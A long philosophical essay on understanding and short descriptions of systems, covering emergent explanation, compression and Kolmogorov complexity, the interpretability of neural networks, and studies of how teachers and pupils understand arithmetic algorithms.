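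Hofstadter accepts that no extra force acts on the dominoes. He describes the lower level as "100 percent responsible" for what happens and yet irrelevant to it. He gives the example of a Chopin étude he fell in love with at eight, when his mother played a record of it. If she had lowered the needle a millisecond later, every air molecule that carried the sound to him would have moved differently, but he would have heard the same music.

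Dennett thinks the objection relies on too narrow an idea of a cause. A restaurant window sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a crowd in New York, but would draw a smaller one in Tokyo, where fewer people read English. Changing the colour of the letters matters much less than changing what they mean to passers-by. This can be tested by varying the signs, and Dennett counts a difference that shows up in such tests as a causal power.

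If a cause has to push something, only dominoes cause dominoes to fall. The number of dominoes in the input row also counts if a cause is anything that would have changed the outcome had it been different. But the primality of 641 is still an odd cause, because nobody can make 641 composite. We can change the number of dominoes in the row, and arithmetic then determines whether the new number is prime. The explanation is therefore partly causal and partly mathematical, and neither part requires a force outside physics.

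### Descriptions that fit anything

Many AI researchers look inside neural networks for world models, which are internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules for how they change. Some take a world model as a sign of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi use the domino example to argue against this, because a model that tracks which dominoes are standing can predict every fall without capturing the explanation in terms of primes.

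Someone could reply that the model should include "641 is prime" as one more state. Gupta and Pruthi warn that this would make the theory impossible to refute, because whenever a world model seemed to leave something out, its defenders could add it as a new abstract state, and the explanation would then come entirely from the choice of states.

A general problem with high-level descriptions is that they can be defined by the outcome they are meant to explain. Suppose we call a machine "quiet" whenever its settings keep the domino up. We can then say that the domino stayed up because the machine was quiet. This explanation works for every machine and every input, and even satisfies Woodward's condition, but we learn nothing from it.

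"Prime" is different because we can check it without looking at the domino. With a few divisions by hand, we can work out that 643 is prime and predict that the domino will stay up. If it falls, either the machine is faulty or we have described it wrongly. New inputs can also distinguish between descriptions that have agreed so far. For inputs from 3 to 8, the domino stays up exactly when the number is odd, but also exactly when it is prime. The number 9 is odd but not prime, so testing it shows which description is right.

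Dennett considers a similar trick, in which someone "describes" a picture of 900 dots by giving it a short name, such as F. But a system with a name for every possible picture needs 2⁹⁰⁰ names, so a typical name would be as long as the list of dots. In the same way, inventing a new state for each case doesn't make the description any shorter.

These tests rule out empty descriptions, but more than one good description may pass them. The philosopher James McAllister points out that data contain many patterns, and he criticises an earlier proposal by Woodward and a colleague for giving no coherent way to tell which patterns are evidence of something in the world. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the same data, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both get rich, and he concludes that both patterns are real.

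### A calculator and its circuit diagram

Someone types 47 × 36 into a pocket calculator, and it shows 1692. The display forms each digit from seven bars, and the bottom-right bar of the last digit is dark. With the circuit diagram, we can explain that no current reaches the bar because a certain transistor is off, and that this transistor is off because of the transistors before it. We can also explain that the bar is dark because the product ends in 2, the only digit that leaves this bar dark.

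"The output is the product" is therefore a high-level description of the calculator. It also meets Woodward's condition, as long as the calculator works and the answer fits on the display. Typing 48 instead of 47 changes the product to 1728 and lights the bar. Typing 12 × 141 or 4 × 423 sends different signals through the chip, but the product is still 1692, so the display stays the same.

This description explains why two calculators with completely different circuits give the same answers. Nobody could learn the reason from either circuit diagram alone. Putnam points out that a machine made of cogs, or a group of clerks with pencils, can have the same organisation as an electronic computer. The description also explains why 36 × 47 gives the same answer as 47 × 36, and why a shopkeeper can trust the total for 47 tickets at £36 each.

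An engineer could try to establish all this from the diagram by checking every pair of numbers with up to eight digits. There are about 10¹⁶ pairs, so at a million pairs a second this would take more than 300 years. A proof would be much quicker, but the engineer would first need the idea that the circuit multiplies.

The diagram also explains things that the high-level description doesn't, such as how long the calculator takes, how much power it uses, and why an eight-digit calculator can't display 99,999 × 99,999, which has ten digits. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, by the philosopher Ned Block, makes a similar comparison. A fault in a program explains the errors of every computer that runs it, whatever the hardware, but an account of the hardware can explain errors due to vibration, which a description of the program doesn't cover.

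"The output is the product" also gives only the function, not the algorithm, so it can't explain why a faulty machine answers 1656. But the circuit diagram doesn't show that 1656 is *wrong*, because the faulty circuit follows the laws of physics as exactly as a good one. Dennett mentions two people who agree about everything a machine will do, but who take it to be running different programs and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer. With a pocket calculator, most people would decide by asking what its makers built it to do, which isn't in the diagram either.

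## The view that some systems have no short description

The last of the five views is that some systems may have no short description. "The output is the product" describes a pocket calculator, and anyone who can multiply can work out every answer from it. Other systems may be so irregular that nobody could work out what they do from anything much shorter than the full specification. If understanding requires a short description, nobody could fully understand such a system.

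### Understanding as compression

When the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld was in graduate school, a fellow student prepared for a logic exam by memorising an entire proof. If he had forgotten even an easy step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers roughly how the proof goes and can work out the rest.

Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that understanding consists of this ability. One person understands something better than another to the extent that they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description in their head. For example, hardly anyone has memorised the first fifty Fibonacci numbers, but many people can produce them from the rule that each is the sum of the two before it. Someone who only knows which button starts a program understands very little, because the program produces the information for them.

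On this account, memorising things does not reduce understanding. Wilkenfeld knows the times table up to 12 by heart, but also knows how to work out any entry by repeated addition, and only the second counts as understanding.

Ted Chiang's file of sums, which Zakai used to argue that networks contain algorithms, illustrates the same point about computers. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), where the example appears, also describes a prize for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia without losing any information. The zip format reduces the file to about 300 megabytes, and by early 2023 the best entry had reduced it to 115. Chiang explains that a program that encodes the rule that force equals mass times acceleration can leave out many words from the physics pages, because it can reconstruct them.

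Arithmetic allows far more compression than Wikipedia. There are 100 million products of two numbers from 0 to 9999. At eight digits each, a list of them has 800 million digits. This program prints the whole list by halving and doubling:

```
for a in range(10000):
  for b in range(10000):
    x, y, total = a, b, 0
    while x > 0:
      if x % 2 == 1: total += y
      x //= 2
      y += y
    print(total)
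```

The program has fewer than 200 characters. If we add two zeros to each 10000, it becomes four characters longer and prints a trillion products.

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) discusses this measure in reply to Chiang. The list of products has a very low Kolmogorov complexity. But if someone chose 800 million digits at random, almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list of digits could generate them.

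### Three rules for noughts and crosses

Lillicrap and Kording apply this idea to neural networks. They say that, so far, people have needed a compact description of a system to understand it meaningfully, and they doubt that networks with broad abilities have one.

There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but according to Lillicrap and Kording, a player who follows three rules will never lose. They know of no similarly short list of rules for Go. Some rules matter more than others, but after the most useful few there are always many more, which together still make a big difference to how well someone plays. People have long tried to reduce Go to instruction books, mostly without success.

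Lillicrap and Kording say this is partly because there are so many possible games. If a game lasts 800 moves and each move offers 100 reasonable choices, there are 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games. Knowledge that rules out half of them still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷.

The number of cases can't be the whole reason, though. There are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ pairs of 1,000-digit numbers, and long multiplication works for all of them. Perfect play in Go also has a short description. A program could try every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose a move that leads to the best result it can force. The program would fit on a page, but no computer could ever finish running it.

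Lillicrap and Kording say we lack a compact way to judge a position *instantly*. A Go network judges positions quickly, but nobody knows a short description of how it does so. Rule 30 is the reverse case, since it has a very short description but, if Wolfram is right about computational irreducibility, its behaviour can't be predicted faster than by running it.

A network that recognises objects or uses language also has to store many facts. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which adults know are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. None of this follows from a general principle. People can recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and writing even 100 characters about each would take about half a million words. Researchers had tried to shrink networks that classify photographs, but couldn't easily get below about 100,000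 adjustable numbers, and people still couldn't understand the smaller networks.

A large system can still be easy to understand. An encyclopedia can't be reduced to a few rules, but a child can quickly learn how it works because the entries are in alphabetical order. A network might likewise combine a simple lookup method with a very long list of facts. But nobody designed it to keep the method separate from the facts, so researchers have to find out whether it does.

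### The comparison with a gas

Many neuroscientists hope for a description of the brain like the one physicists have for gases, which uses a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, instead of tracking every molecule.

Lillicrap and Kording think it is misleading to compare a brain or a neural network to a gas. All the atoms in a gas are alike, so swapping two of them makes no difference, and they keep no trace of what happened to them long ago. Each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry the effects of events as far back as birth. The same applies to the weights of a network. A unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 0.2 outputs 1.6, but swapping the weights changes the output to 1.9. The average weight is the same in both cases, so we couldn't use it to predict which output we would get.

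They also argue that a compact model of the brain could not do what the brain does. To recognise balloons, it would have to contain the facts about balloons, and then it would no longer be compact. They make an exception for simpler tasks, such as the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we turn our heads, for which scientists already have good models.

This is a strong argument against a short description that replaces the network, but a weaker one against a short description that explains only some of what the network does. Temperature, for example, is a useful description of a gas even though it doesn't specify where any molecule is.

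### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording would rather understand how a network comes about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, even though the trained network has millions of weights. The code specifies the architecture (the units and how they connect), the objective (the error that training tries to reduce) and the learning rule (how each weight changes). Students can learn all of this in a course, and engineers can change it to build something new. The weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already does.

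Lillicrap and Kording recommend the same approach to neuroscience. Human DNA contains at most about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that is repetitive or doesn't code for anything. So the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be much simpler than an adult's brain after decades of learning. Instead of asking how the brain works, they suggest, neuroscientists should ask "how it learns to work".

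In one sense, the training recipe can fully specify what a network learned. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its training code, the rules and the random seed would fit in a small file. In principle, anyone who ran that file under the same conditions would get identical weights. The weights therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, although nobody can interpret them.

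Knowing the recipe gives us much less of the understanding most people care about, as Gyges pointed out. Someone who knew the recipe for the network that distinguishes wolves from dogs could still be surprised to find that it relies on snow. So Lillicrap and Kording are right that knowing the recipe gives us important understanding, but mainly of the training process.

A better theory of training could narrow this gap. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that researchers who look inside trained networks have mostly described the mechanisms they find, and that there is plenty of room to study how and why those mechanisms form. If we knew which training recipes lead to which mechanisms, we could learn something about a network before examining its internals.

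### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording wrote that no existing method for studying networks gave a good understanding of well-known systems such as AlphaGo or the language model GPT-2. Researchers can now do more, at least with small models.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model with 67 million parameters, whose weights form large tables. It splits each table into simple pieces that add up to approximately the original. As in a times table, each entry in a piece is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. A piece with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns therefore has a million entries but can be described with 2,000 numbers.

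Splitting a table this way is easy, and there are endless ways to do it. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split in which only a few pieces matter for each input. To check this, they remove the other pieces, wholly or partly, in whatever combination changes the output most, and see whether the output stays nearly the same. Many of the pieces have recognisable functions. The researchers traced how some of them work together to close a bracket or to choose between words like "his" and "her". They also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, which changed the model's behaviour as they intended.

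This suggests that a description can be long as a whole but short for each question, just as a reader can look up one encyclopedia entry without reading the rest. But the model is about 15,000 times smaller than Mistral Large 4. Lillicrap and Kording also had a much harder test in mind than editing one part of a small model. They said that with a really good description of how trained networks work, programmers could write a powerful network for Go or image recognition without training it.

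### How many programs have a short description?

Researchers who look inside neural networks generally assume that people can find an understandable description of what happens in them. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that these researchers don't yet share a formal definition of such a description.

Seiller offers a definition of one kind, the succinct algorithm. We first choose a function f that says how long a description may be for a program of a given size. The only requirement is that f(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the description must become a smaller and smaller fraction of the program. A program P then has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

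size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

Seiller doesn't say which f is best. If f is the square root, a program of 10,000 bits may have a description of up to 100 bits. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 trillion bits, so its description could be four million bits long (500 kilobytes, about the length of a novel) and still count as succinct.

Seiller then states that as programs get longer, the proportion with a succinct algorithm tends to zero. This is because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten bits but only 15 strings of three bits or fewer, counting the empty one. If each short string describes one ten-bit string, at least 1,009 of the ten-bit strings have no short description.

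The shortage is far worse for longer programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, which we can treat as programs, and 2¹⁰¹ − 1 descriptions of up to 100 bits. The proportion of programs with a description is therefore at most

(2¹⁰¹ − 1) / 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ < 1 / 2⁹⁸⁹⁹

So fewer than one program in 2⁹⁸⁹⁹ has a description this short, and 2⁹⁸⁹⁹ is a number with 2,980 digits.

The calculation assumes that each description stands for only one program. Because one algorithm can have many implementations, this requires a fixed procedure, such as a particular compiler, that always turns the same description into the same program. Seiller mentions such a procedure when linking succinct algorithms to Kolmogorov complexity.

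For example, suppose a 10,000-bit program multiplies by halving and doubling, but uses only its first 1,000 bits. The other 9,000 bits can be anything, so "it multiplies by halving and doubling" is true of at least 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs. That is far more than the counting argument allows for all short descriptions together. If we add more unused bits, the description still covers at least one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of all programs of that length, so the proportion doesn't shrink towards zero.

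The count shows that nobody could rebuild most programs, bit for bit, from a short description, but most programs may still have a short, true description of what they do. People who want a high-level description usually want one of this kind, since they expect it to leave out most of the parts. A description can also leave out too much, as "It is a program" does, because it is true of every program in the count.

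A network with a trillion weights set at random would produce gibberish, but training finds some of the very rare settings that predict text well. These settings may be unusual in other ways too, just as nearly all possible pictures of 900 dots have no pattern but most of the pictures people draw do. Seiller applies the result only to "generic" settings of the weights, and thinks that if a trained network has a succinct algorithm, it should be possible to describe that algorithm from the training data. The count is a reason not to assume that a trained network has a short description, but it is almost no evidence about whether a particular network has one.

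### Fire and embers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, are more hopeful that people can understand intelligence. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to fire. Long before modern chemistry, people could have noticed that fire burns in many places and in much the same way each time. This suggests that fire has some general explanation, unlike last week's winning lottery numbers.

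Intelligence shows similar regularities. People invented nuclear reactors with the same kind of brain that their ancestors used to make stone axes, and didn't first have to evolve a special brain area for reactors. If every skill had needed its own mechanism in the brain, there might have been no general principles of intelligence to discover.

A shorter page on the same site, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, applies the argument to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when AIs work, "they work for reasons", because they succeed too consistently, and in too many areas, for it to be chance. People have already found a few of the reasons. For example, language models sometimes output that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the models processing the numbers as dates.

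The argument shows that there are reasons behind a network's behaviour, but not that there are few of them. A telephone directory also gives consistent answers, and there is a reason for every number in it, but nobody can shorten it much. A better argument is that networks can deal with new cases, such as Zakai's invented name Crevyzik, while a directory is useless for anyone who isn't in it. A network that handles new cases must have learned some pattern that goes beyond its examples, though this doesn't show how much of its behaviour depends on such patterns.

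Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a large language model may have no complete short description. The same behaviour could come from machinery in a thousand places inside it. But we understand what fire is even though nobody can predict which splinter of a burning log will become the first ember to float away.

They use a car's differential, the gears that let its wheels turn at different speeds, to explain what they would expect of a good description. Someone who knows how the gears fit together can't predict everything that a simulation of every atom could, because the teeth may wear down and slip. But that person can predict very precisely how the gears turn while the teeth fit, and knows that the description doesn't cover worn teeth.

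Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Lillicrap and Kording that a large network may have no complete short description. They differ more in how much they expect to learn from an incomplete one. If the details it leaves out are like embers, we can mostly ignore them. But Lillicrap and Kording say that simplified Go systems tend to play worse, so some of those details are what make the network play well. I expect a language model to have both kinds of detail. A short description might explain how the model looks up a fact about balloons, but we would still need the long list of facts to predict what it will say about them.

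### Short descriptions that are hard to understand

Even if a short description exists, it may not help anyone. Logicians normally use several symbols, for words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one symbol is enough. If A ↑ B means "not both A and B", then "not A" is A ↑ A, and "A or B" is

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

In 1917 Jean Nicod replaced the usual axioms of basic logic with a single one, written using only the Sheffer stroke, a symbol meaning "not both". The philosopher Paul Humphreys later pointed out that such systems are more unified than ordinary logic but much harder to understand. The proof that Wilkenfeld's fellow student had to memorise was about a system that used only this symbol.

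Wilkenfeld replies that most people can only learn the one-symbol system by brute memorisation, so they haven't compressed anything. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, suggest adding the length of the rules to the length of everything we want to say with them. Nicod's axiom shortens the rules but lengthens ordinary statements so much that the total goes up. For a logician who studies how the symbols relate, though, discovering that one symbol is enough is an advance in understanding.

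Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "shadow" of understanding, not understanding itself. A person who understands a subject has a mental model of how its parts relate, and doesn't need to store what the model lets them predict. But people can also compress information without learning anything about its subject. A stenographer could make Tycho Brahe's records of the planets much shorter by rewriting them in shorthand, which uses only patterns in the notation. Kepler shortened the same records by finding three laws of planetary motion.

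Queloz and Beckmann also explain why people like short principles so much. We need to teach and to show others that we know what we are doing, and a few clear rules make both easier. A network that learns only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to end up with what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to explain.

A description with a short total length is useful only if people can also draw conclusions from it in a reasonable time. The file that regenerates AlphaZero's weights is short, and so is the program that plays perfect Go by trying every sequence of moves. Neither helps anyone understand the game, because drawing conclusions from them takes far too much work.

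A short description also has to be true. Chiang describes a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company in 2013. To save space, the machine stored similar-looking parts of a page only once. When someone copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, the copy gave all three as 14.13. The numbers were sharp, so the copy didn't look wrong. A short account of a network can mislead in the same way. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging explanations of networks by their description length, but it measures both how complex an explanation is and how faithful it is to the network.

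Finally, people can understand some systems whose descriptions are long. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers wrote its code by hand, and they can look at any part of it and work out what it does and how it fits with the rest. They can understand the program without compressing it into a few rules because they never have to think about all of it at once.

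## What people and language models know when they can carry out an algorithm

A pupil who has been away from school tells the teacher that he doesn't understand the formula A = L × B. The teacher explains that you multiply a rectangle's length by its breadth to get its area. "Oh, I see," says the pupil, and he gets the exercises right. The first question on which the five views disagree is whether being able to carry out an algorithm brings understanding with it, and whether this pupil now understands the formula is a simple case of that question.

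In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, Skemp (1976), who worked on mathematics education, says that teachers and pupils use "understanding" with two meanings. Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why. Instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it. Skemp used to call this "rules without reasons" and didn't count it as understanding, until he realised how many people meant this by the word.

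### Rules without reasons

A rule learned without its reason tends to fail when the question changes slightly. A student teacher, Peter Burney, asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The children answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it wasn't 300 square yards, they said area is always in square centimetres.

Skemp also describes a boy who had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the decimal points, multiplying the whole numbers, and then putting the point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two original numbers combined. For 4.8 × 0.6, this gives 48 × 6 = 288 and then 2.88, which is right. The boy then used the method for division. For 4.8 ÷ 0.6 he got 48 ÷ 6 = 8 and then 0.08, but the answer is 8. Ignoring the points makes both numbers ten times too big, so their product is a hundred times too big and needs correcting. In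 division the two factors of ten cancel, so the quotient is already right. Skemp thought the boy was sensibly extending what he knew, but the boy had no way to tell where the rule would stop working.

Skemp prefers relational understanding, but he lists advantages of instrumental understanding. Rules are usually easier to learn, quickly produce a page of right answers, and are often faster and more reliable to use. Even mathematicians who know the reasons behind the rules therefore often work by rule. One of his examples is "minus times minus equals plus", which is easy to remember but hard to explain.

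Ruth McNeill, whose story Askey (1999) reprints in *Knowing and Teaching Elementary Mathematics*, never got past that rule. She felt that multiplying makes things more intense, so two negative numbers ought to give a very negative result, and nobody could persuade her otherwise. In the end she decided to "pretend to agree". She went on to do algebra, geometry and trigonometry in the advanced classes, and gave up mathematics for German as soon as she could. Askey also reprints a proof from a textbook by Gelfand and Shen that would have answered her. Since −3 + 3 = 0,

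(−3 + 3) × (−5) = 0

(−3) × (−5) + 3 × (−5) = 0

The second product is −15, so the first must be 15. The proof relies on multiplying each part of a sum separately, which is also why long multiplication works. McNeill could apply the rule for years without knowing the proof.

Skemp compares the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. When he first stayed in a new town, he learned a few fixed routes, such as the way from his lodgings to a colleague's office. Later he explored the town to build a mental map. Someone who knows only fixed routes is lost after one wrong turn, but someone with a map can work out a new route from wherever they are. Anyone watching Skemp walk would have found it hard to tell whether he was following a route or exploring. For the same reason, he thought it very hard to tell from written answers which kind of understanding a pupil has, and recommended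 talking to the pupil.

### What teachers said about 123 × 645

Liping Ma, who had taught in a village school during China's Cultural Revolution, talked to the teachers. For her doctoral research she gave 23 American and 72 Chinese elementary school teachers the same four classroom problems. In one of them, several pupils multiply 123 by 645 without moving each line across:

| | The pupils' working | The correct working |
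|---|---|---|
| Line for the 5 | 615 | 615 |
| Line for the 4 | 492 | 4,920 |
| Line for the 6 | 738 | 73,800 |
| Total | 1,845 | 79,335 |

(The correct working includes the zeros that many schools leave out.) Ma asked the teachers what they would do about this. All of them thought the pupils had failed to learn something and weren't just being careless, but they disagreed about what it was.

Ma distinguished teachers who knew only the procedure from those who could also explain why it works. According to The American Prospect, 92% of the Chinese teachers explained the problem conceptually, through place value and the distributive law, the rule that you can multiply a sum piece by piece. Many of the Americans treated the error as a slip in the procedure. One said, "I can't remember that rule. I can't remember why you do that." Some American teachers split the problem into 123 × 600, 123 ×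 40 and 123 × 5, but others who spoke of the "tens" or "hundreds" column seemed to use the words only as labels. On another of the four problems, subtraction with borrowing, 70% of the American teachers and 14% of the Chinese showed only procedural knowledge.

Barbeau (2000), a mathematician who reviewed Ma's book, quotes one of the Chinese teachers, Teacher Wong. She would tell the pupils that the 4 in 645 means four tens, so multiplying 123 by it gives 492 *tens*, and the 2 belongs in the tens column. Ma found that the Chinese teachers tended not to stop at an explanation in words, and also justified the method in symbols:

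123 × 645 = 123 × (600 + 40 + 5) = 73,800 + 4,920 + 615 = 79,335

Someone who knows this can work out what the pupils calculated. By adding five, four and six lots of 123, they multiplied 123 by 15. Their method gives the right answer only when the bottom number has a single digit (or the top number is 0). Their total passes two of the usual checks. Its last digit is right, by luck, and casting out nines doesn't detect the mistake because moving a line one column to the left doesn't change its remainder on division by 9. Only the size of the total shows that it is wrong, since the product must be more than 100 × 600 = 60,000.

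The study is weak evidence about the two countries. American Scientist (2000) calls the American sample small and nonrandom, though it accepts Ma's evidence that these teachers were better than average. More than half of them had a master's degree or were about to get one, while Chinese teachers typically left school after ninth grade and then trained for two or three years. But even a small sample can show that some people multiply correctly without being able to explain why the method works.

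Ma's interviews measure how people explain a method, which is not quite the same as whether they understand it. A teacher might know the reason and still think that a reminder to move the numbers over is the best help for a struggling pupil. This can't be true of the teacher who couldn't remember the reason. It also seems unlikely that the Americans had just learned less about how to teach. *Do the Math*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, describes a later study in which American teachers knew more than Chinese teachers about theories of teaching, but less of the mathematics.

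Someone who takes the 4 in 645 for a plain 4 seems not to know what that part of the method is, much as someone who takes a spark plug for a decoration doesn't know the engine. On this reading, Ma's test is a fair test of knowing the mechanism. But then anyone who thinks that knowing the mechanism is enough for understanding has the same problem as with the chess network, because engineers mostly don't know what the numbers inside a network stand for. A defender of that view could reply that all these teachers understood long multiplication, since they knew the steps and what the steps are for, and that the Chinese teachers also understood the number system, but this seems a less natural description.

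### Whether practice brings understanding

People who learn a rule without understanding why it works may also forget the rule. In another problem, Ma asked teachers to calculate 1¾ ÷ ½. All 72 Chinese teachers got it right, but only 9 of the 23 Americans gave a correct answer in its final form, and American Scientist notes that many of these were recalling "invert and multiply" without being able to explain it. Ma also asked for a story that fits the calculation. One Chinese teacher suggested asking how many half-kilogram bags 1¾ kilograms of sugar would fill. Sixty-five of the Chinese teachers and one of the Americans produced a correct story.

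These results fit Skemp's claim that connected ideas are easier to remember than separate rules, but more practice by the Chinese teachers could also explain them. A better comparison comes from two groups that Ma interviewed later, 26 trainee teachers and 20 ninth-grade pupils from a mediocre school in Shanghai. Barbeau reports that the groups were equally good at the calculations but the trainees seemed to have a firmer grasp of the ideas. If so, two people can carry out an algorithm equally well and differ in how well they understand it.

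In 1999 the psychologists Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Martha Alibali tested whether teaching one kind of knowledge produces the other. They gave children in fourth and fifth grade problems such as

3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __

Children often write 12 in the gap, because they take the equals sign as an instruction to add up what came before it. Some of the children had a short lesson on what it means for two sides to be equal, and others had one on a correct procedure. Both groups got better at solving the problems and at answering questions about the idea of equality. But the children who had learned the procedure did worse when they had to apply it to new kinds of problem.

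For example, suppose a child learns to add up the numbers on the left and subtract the number on the right. For the problem above, this gives 12 − 3 = 9, which is correct. If the problem is 3 + 4 + 5 = __ − 3, the same rule gives 9, but the answer is 15. A child who knows that both sides must be equal can solve both problems without a new rule.

So procedural and conceptual knowledge seem to grow together, though how well they do so depends on which comes first. This gives some support to the mechanism view, because the children who practised a procedure did come to understand more. Ma also thinks that skill and understanding strengthen each other. Askey says that pupils need both, because a pupil who knows only a procedure has too little to build on, as does one who has only a mental picture of easy fractions such as ½.

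Practice doesn't always have this effect. Ding et al. (2019) compared what American and Chinese pupils understood about the basic laws of arithmetic. By the end of fourth grade, some of the Chinese pupils had an explicit understanding of the distributive law and of the associative law, which says that (2 × 3) × 4 equals 2 × (3 × 4). Almost none of the American pupils did. Understanding also increased with grade among the Chinese pupils but not among the Americans. The American pupils presumably did plenty of arithmetic in those years, so something other than practice must explain the difference.

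### Why people think they know how a zip works

McNeill knew that she didn't understand her rule, but many people don't notice the gaps in their understanding, as Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in experiments on everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

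People rated their understanding of a device lower after they tried to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings dropped more for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The difference between mechanisms and procedures matters most here. People who wrongly think they can cook pasta soon find out when they try. But a zip closes even for people who don't know how it works, so using it every day makes it feel familiar without testing their explanation. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may answer an easier question than the one they are asked. Someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. *Illusions of Understanding in the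 Sciences* adds that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

Rozenblit and Keil measured how people judged their own knowledge of mechanisms. They found that most people don't know how a zip works, which someone who thinks that knowing a system's mechanism is enough to understand it has no reason to reject. An engineer who feels they understand a language model could try the same exercise by writing down, step by step, how the model gets from a particular question to its answer, and seeing which steps they can't explain.

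### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

Reid and Vempala's *Does GPT Really Get It?* (2024) proposes a scale for measuring how well a person or a program understands an algorithm. It illustrates the scale with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, in the version that uses remainders. For 24 and 15, dividing 24 by 15 leaves 9, dividing 15 by 9 leaves 6, dividing 9 by 6 leaves 3, and dividing 6 by 3 leaves nothing, so the answer is 3.

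| Level | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Getting the right answer for simple inputs | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Showing every step for a given input | Do the same for 462 and 948, and show the working |
| 3. Representation | Writing out the algorithm for any input | Write a program for any two whole numbers |
| 4. Exemplification and explanation | Finding an input with a certain property, or explaining the algorithm to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55 |
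| 5. Extrapolation and counterfactual reasoning | Saying what happens if the input or the algorithm changes | If x is greater than y, does doubling x always mean more divisions? |

Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could pass the first three levels. One could answer the level 4 example by running the method on all 54 numbers, but someone who understands the method can take a shortcut. It takes longest when the numbers shrink as slowly as possible, which happens when each number goes into the one before it only once. The Fibonacci numbers shrink this way, so the answer is 34, the Fibonacci number just before 55, and the remainders are 21, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The answer to the level 5 question is no, because 3 and 2 take two divisions while 6 and 2 take only one.

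The scale rests on Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2013 account of understanding, published six years before he argued that understanding is compression. On the 2013 account, someone understands a thing if they have a mental representation of it that they can modify to draw useful conclusions. Skemp's map of the town is a good example, because he could use it to plan routes he had never walked. Wilkenfeld doesn't say what form the representation must take, so the account can apply to a brain or a computer. Reid and Vempala turn the account into a test by asking how much someone can do with the representation, from repeating a procedure to working out what would happen if the procedure changed.

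Ma's problem about 123 × 645 would fit at level 5. The pupils used a different algorithm from the standard one, and a teacher who understands the standard one can explain how the two differ and when they would give the same answer.

Reid and Vempala tried the scale on 34 university students taking courses in algorithms. Each student got five questions, one for each level, about either Euclid's method or the harder Ford–Fulkerson algorithm. Ford–Fulkerson calculates how much can flow through a network of pipes by repeatedly finding a route from start to end with spare capacity and sending as much as possible along it, until no such route is left. Most of the students (85%) said they understood their algorithm. Reid and Vempala excluded the rest, along with those who answered fewer than half the questions, which left 10 doctoral students and 13 undergraduates.

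The average score fell with each level. The doctoral students and undergraduates didn't differ significantly on the first three levels, but the doctoral students did better on the last two. The study was small, and Reid and Vempala mention that tiredness may have affected the answers. Still, like Ma's interviews in Shanghai, it suggests that people who are about equally good at running an algorithm can differ in what else they can do with it.

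A defender of the mechanism view could accept levels 1 to 3 and say that the other two measure general mathematical ability. This is a good objection to some of the questions, such as the one that asks whether you can find the greatest common divisor of three numbers a, b and c by first finding it for a and b, then for b and c, and then for the two results. You can, but this is true whatever method you use to find greatest common divisors. The objection works less well for the question about 55. The subtraction version of Euclid's method needs only 8 steps to make 55 and 34 equal, but 54 steps for 55 and 1. Someone who answers 34 is using knowledge of the version with remainders, so the question tests understanding of that algorithm.

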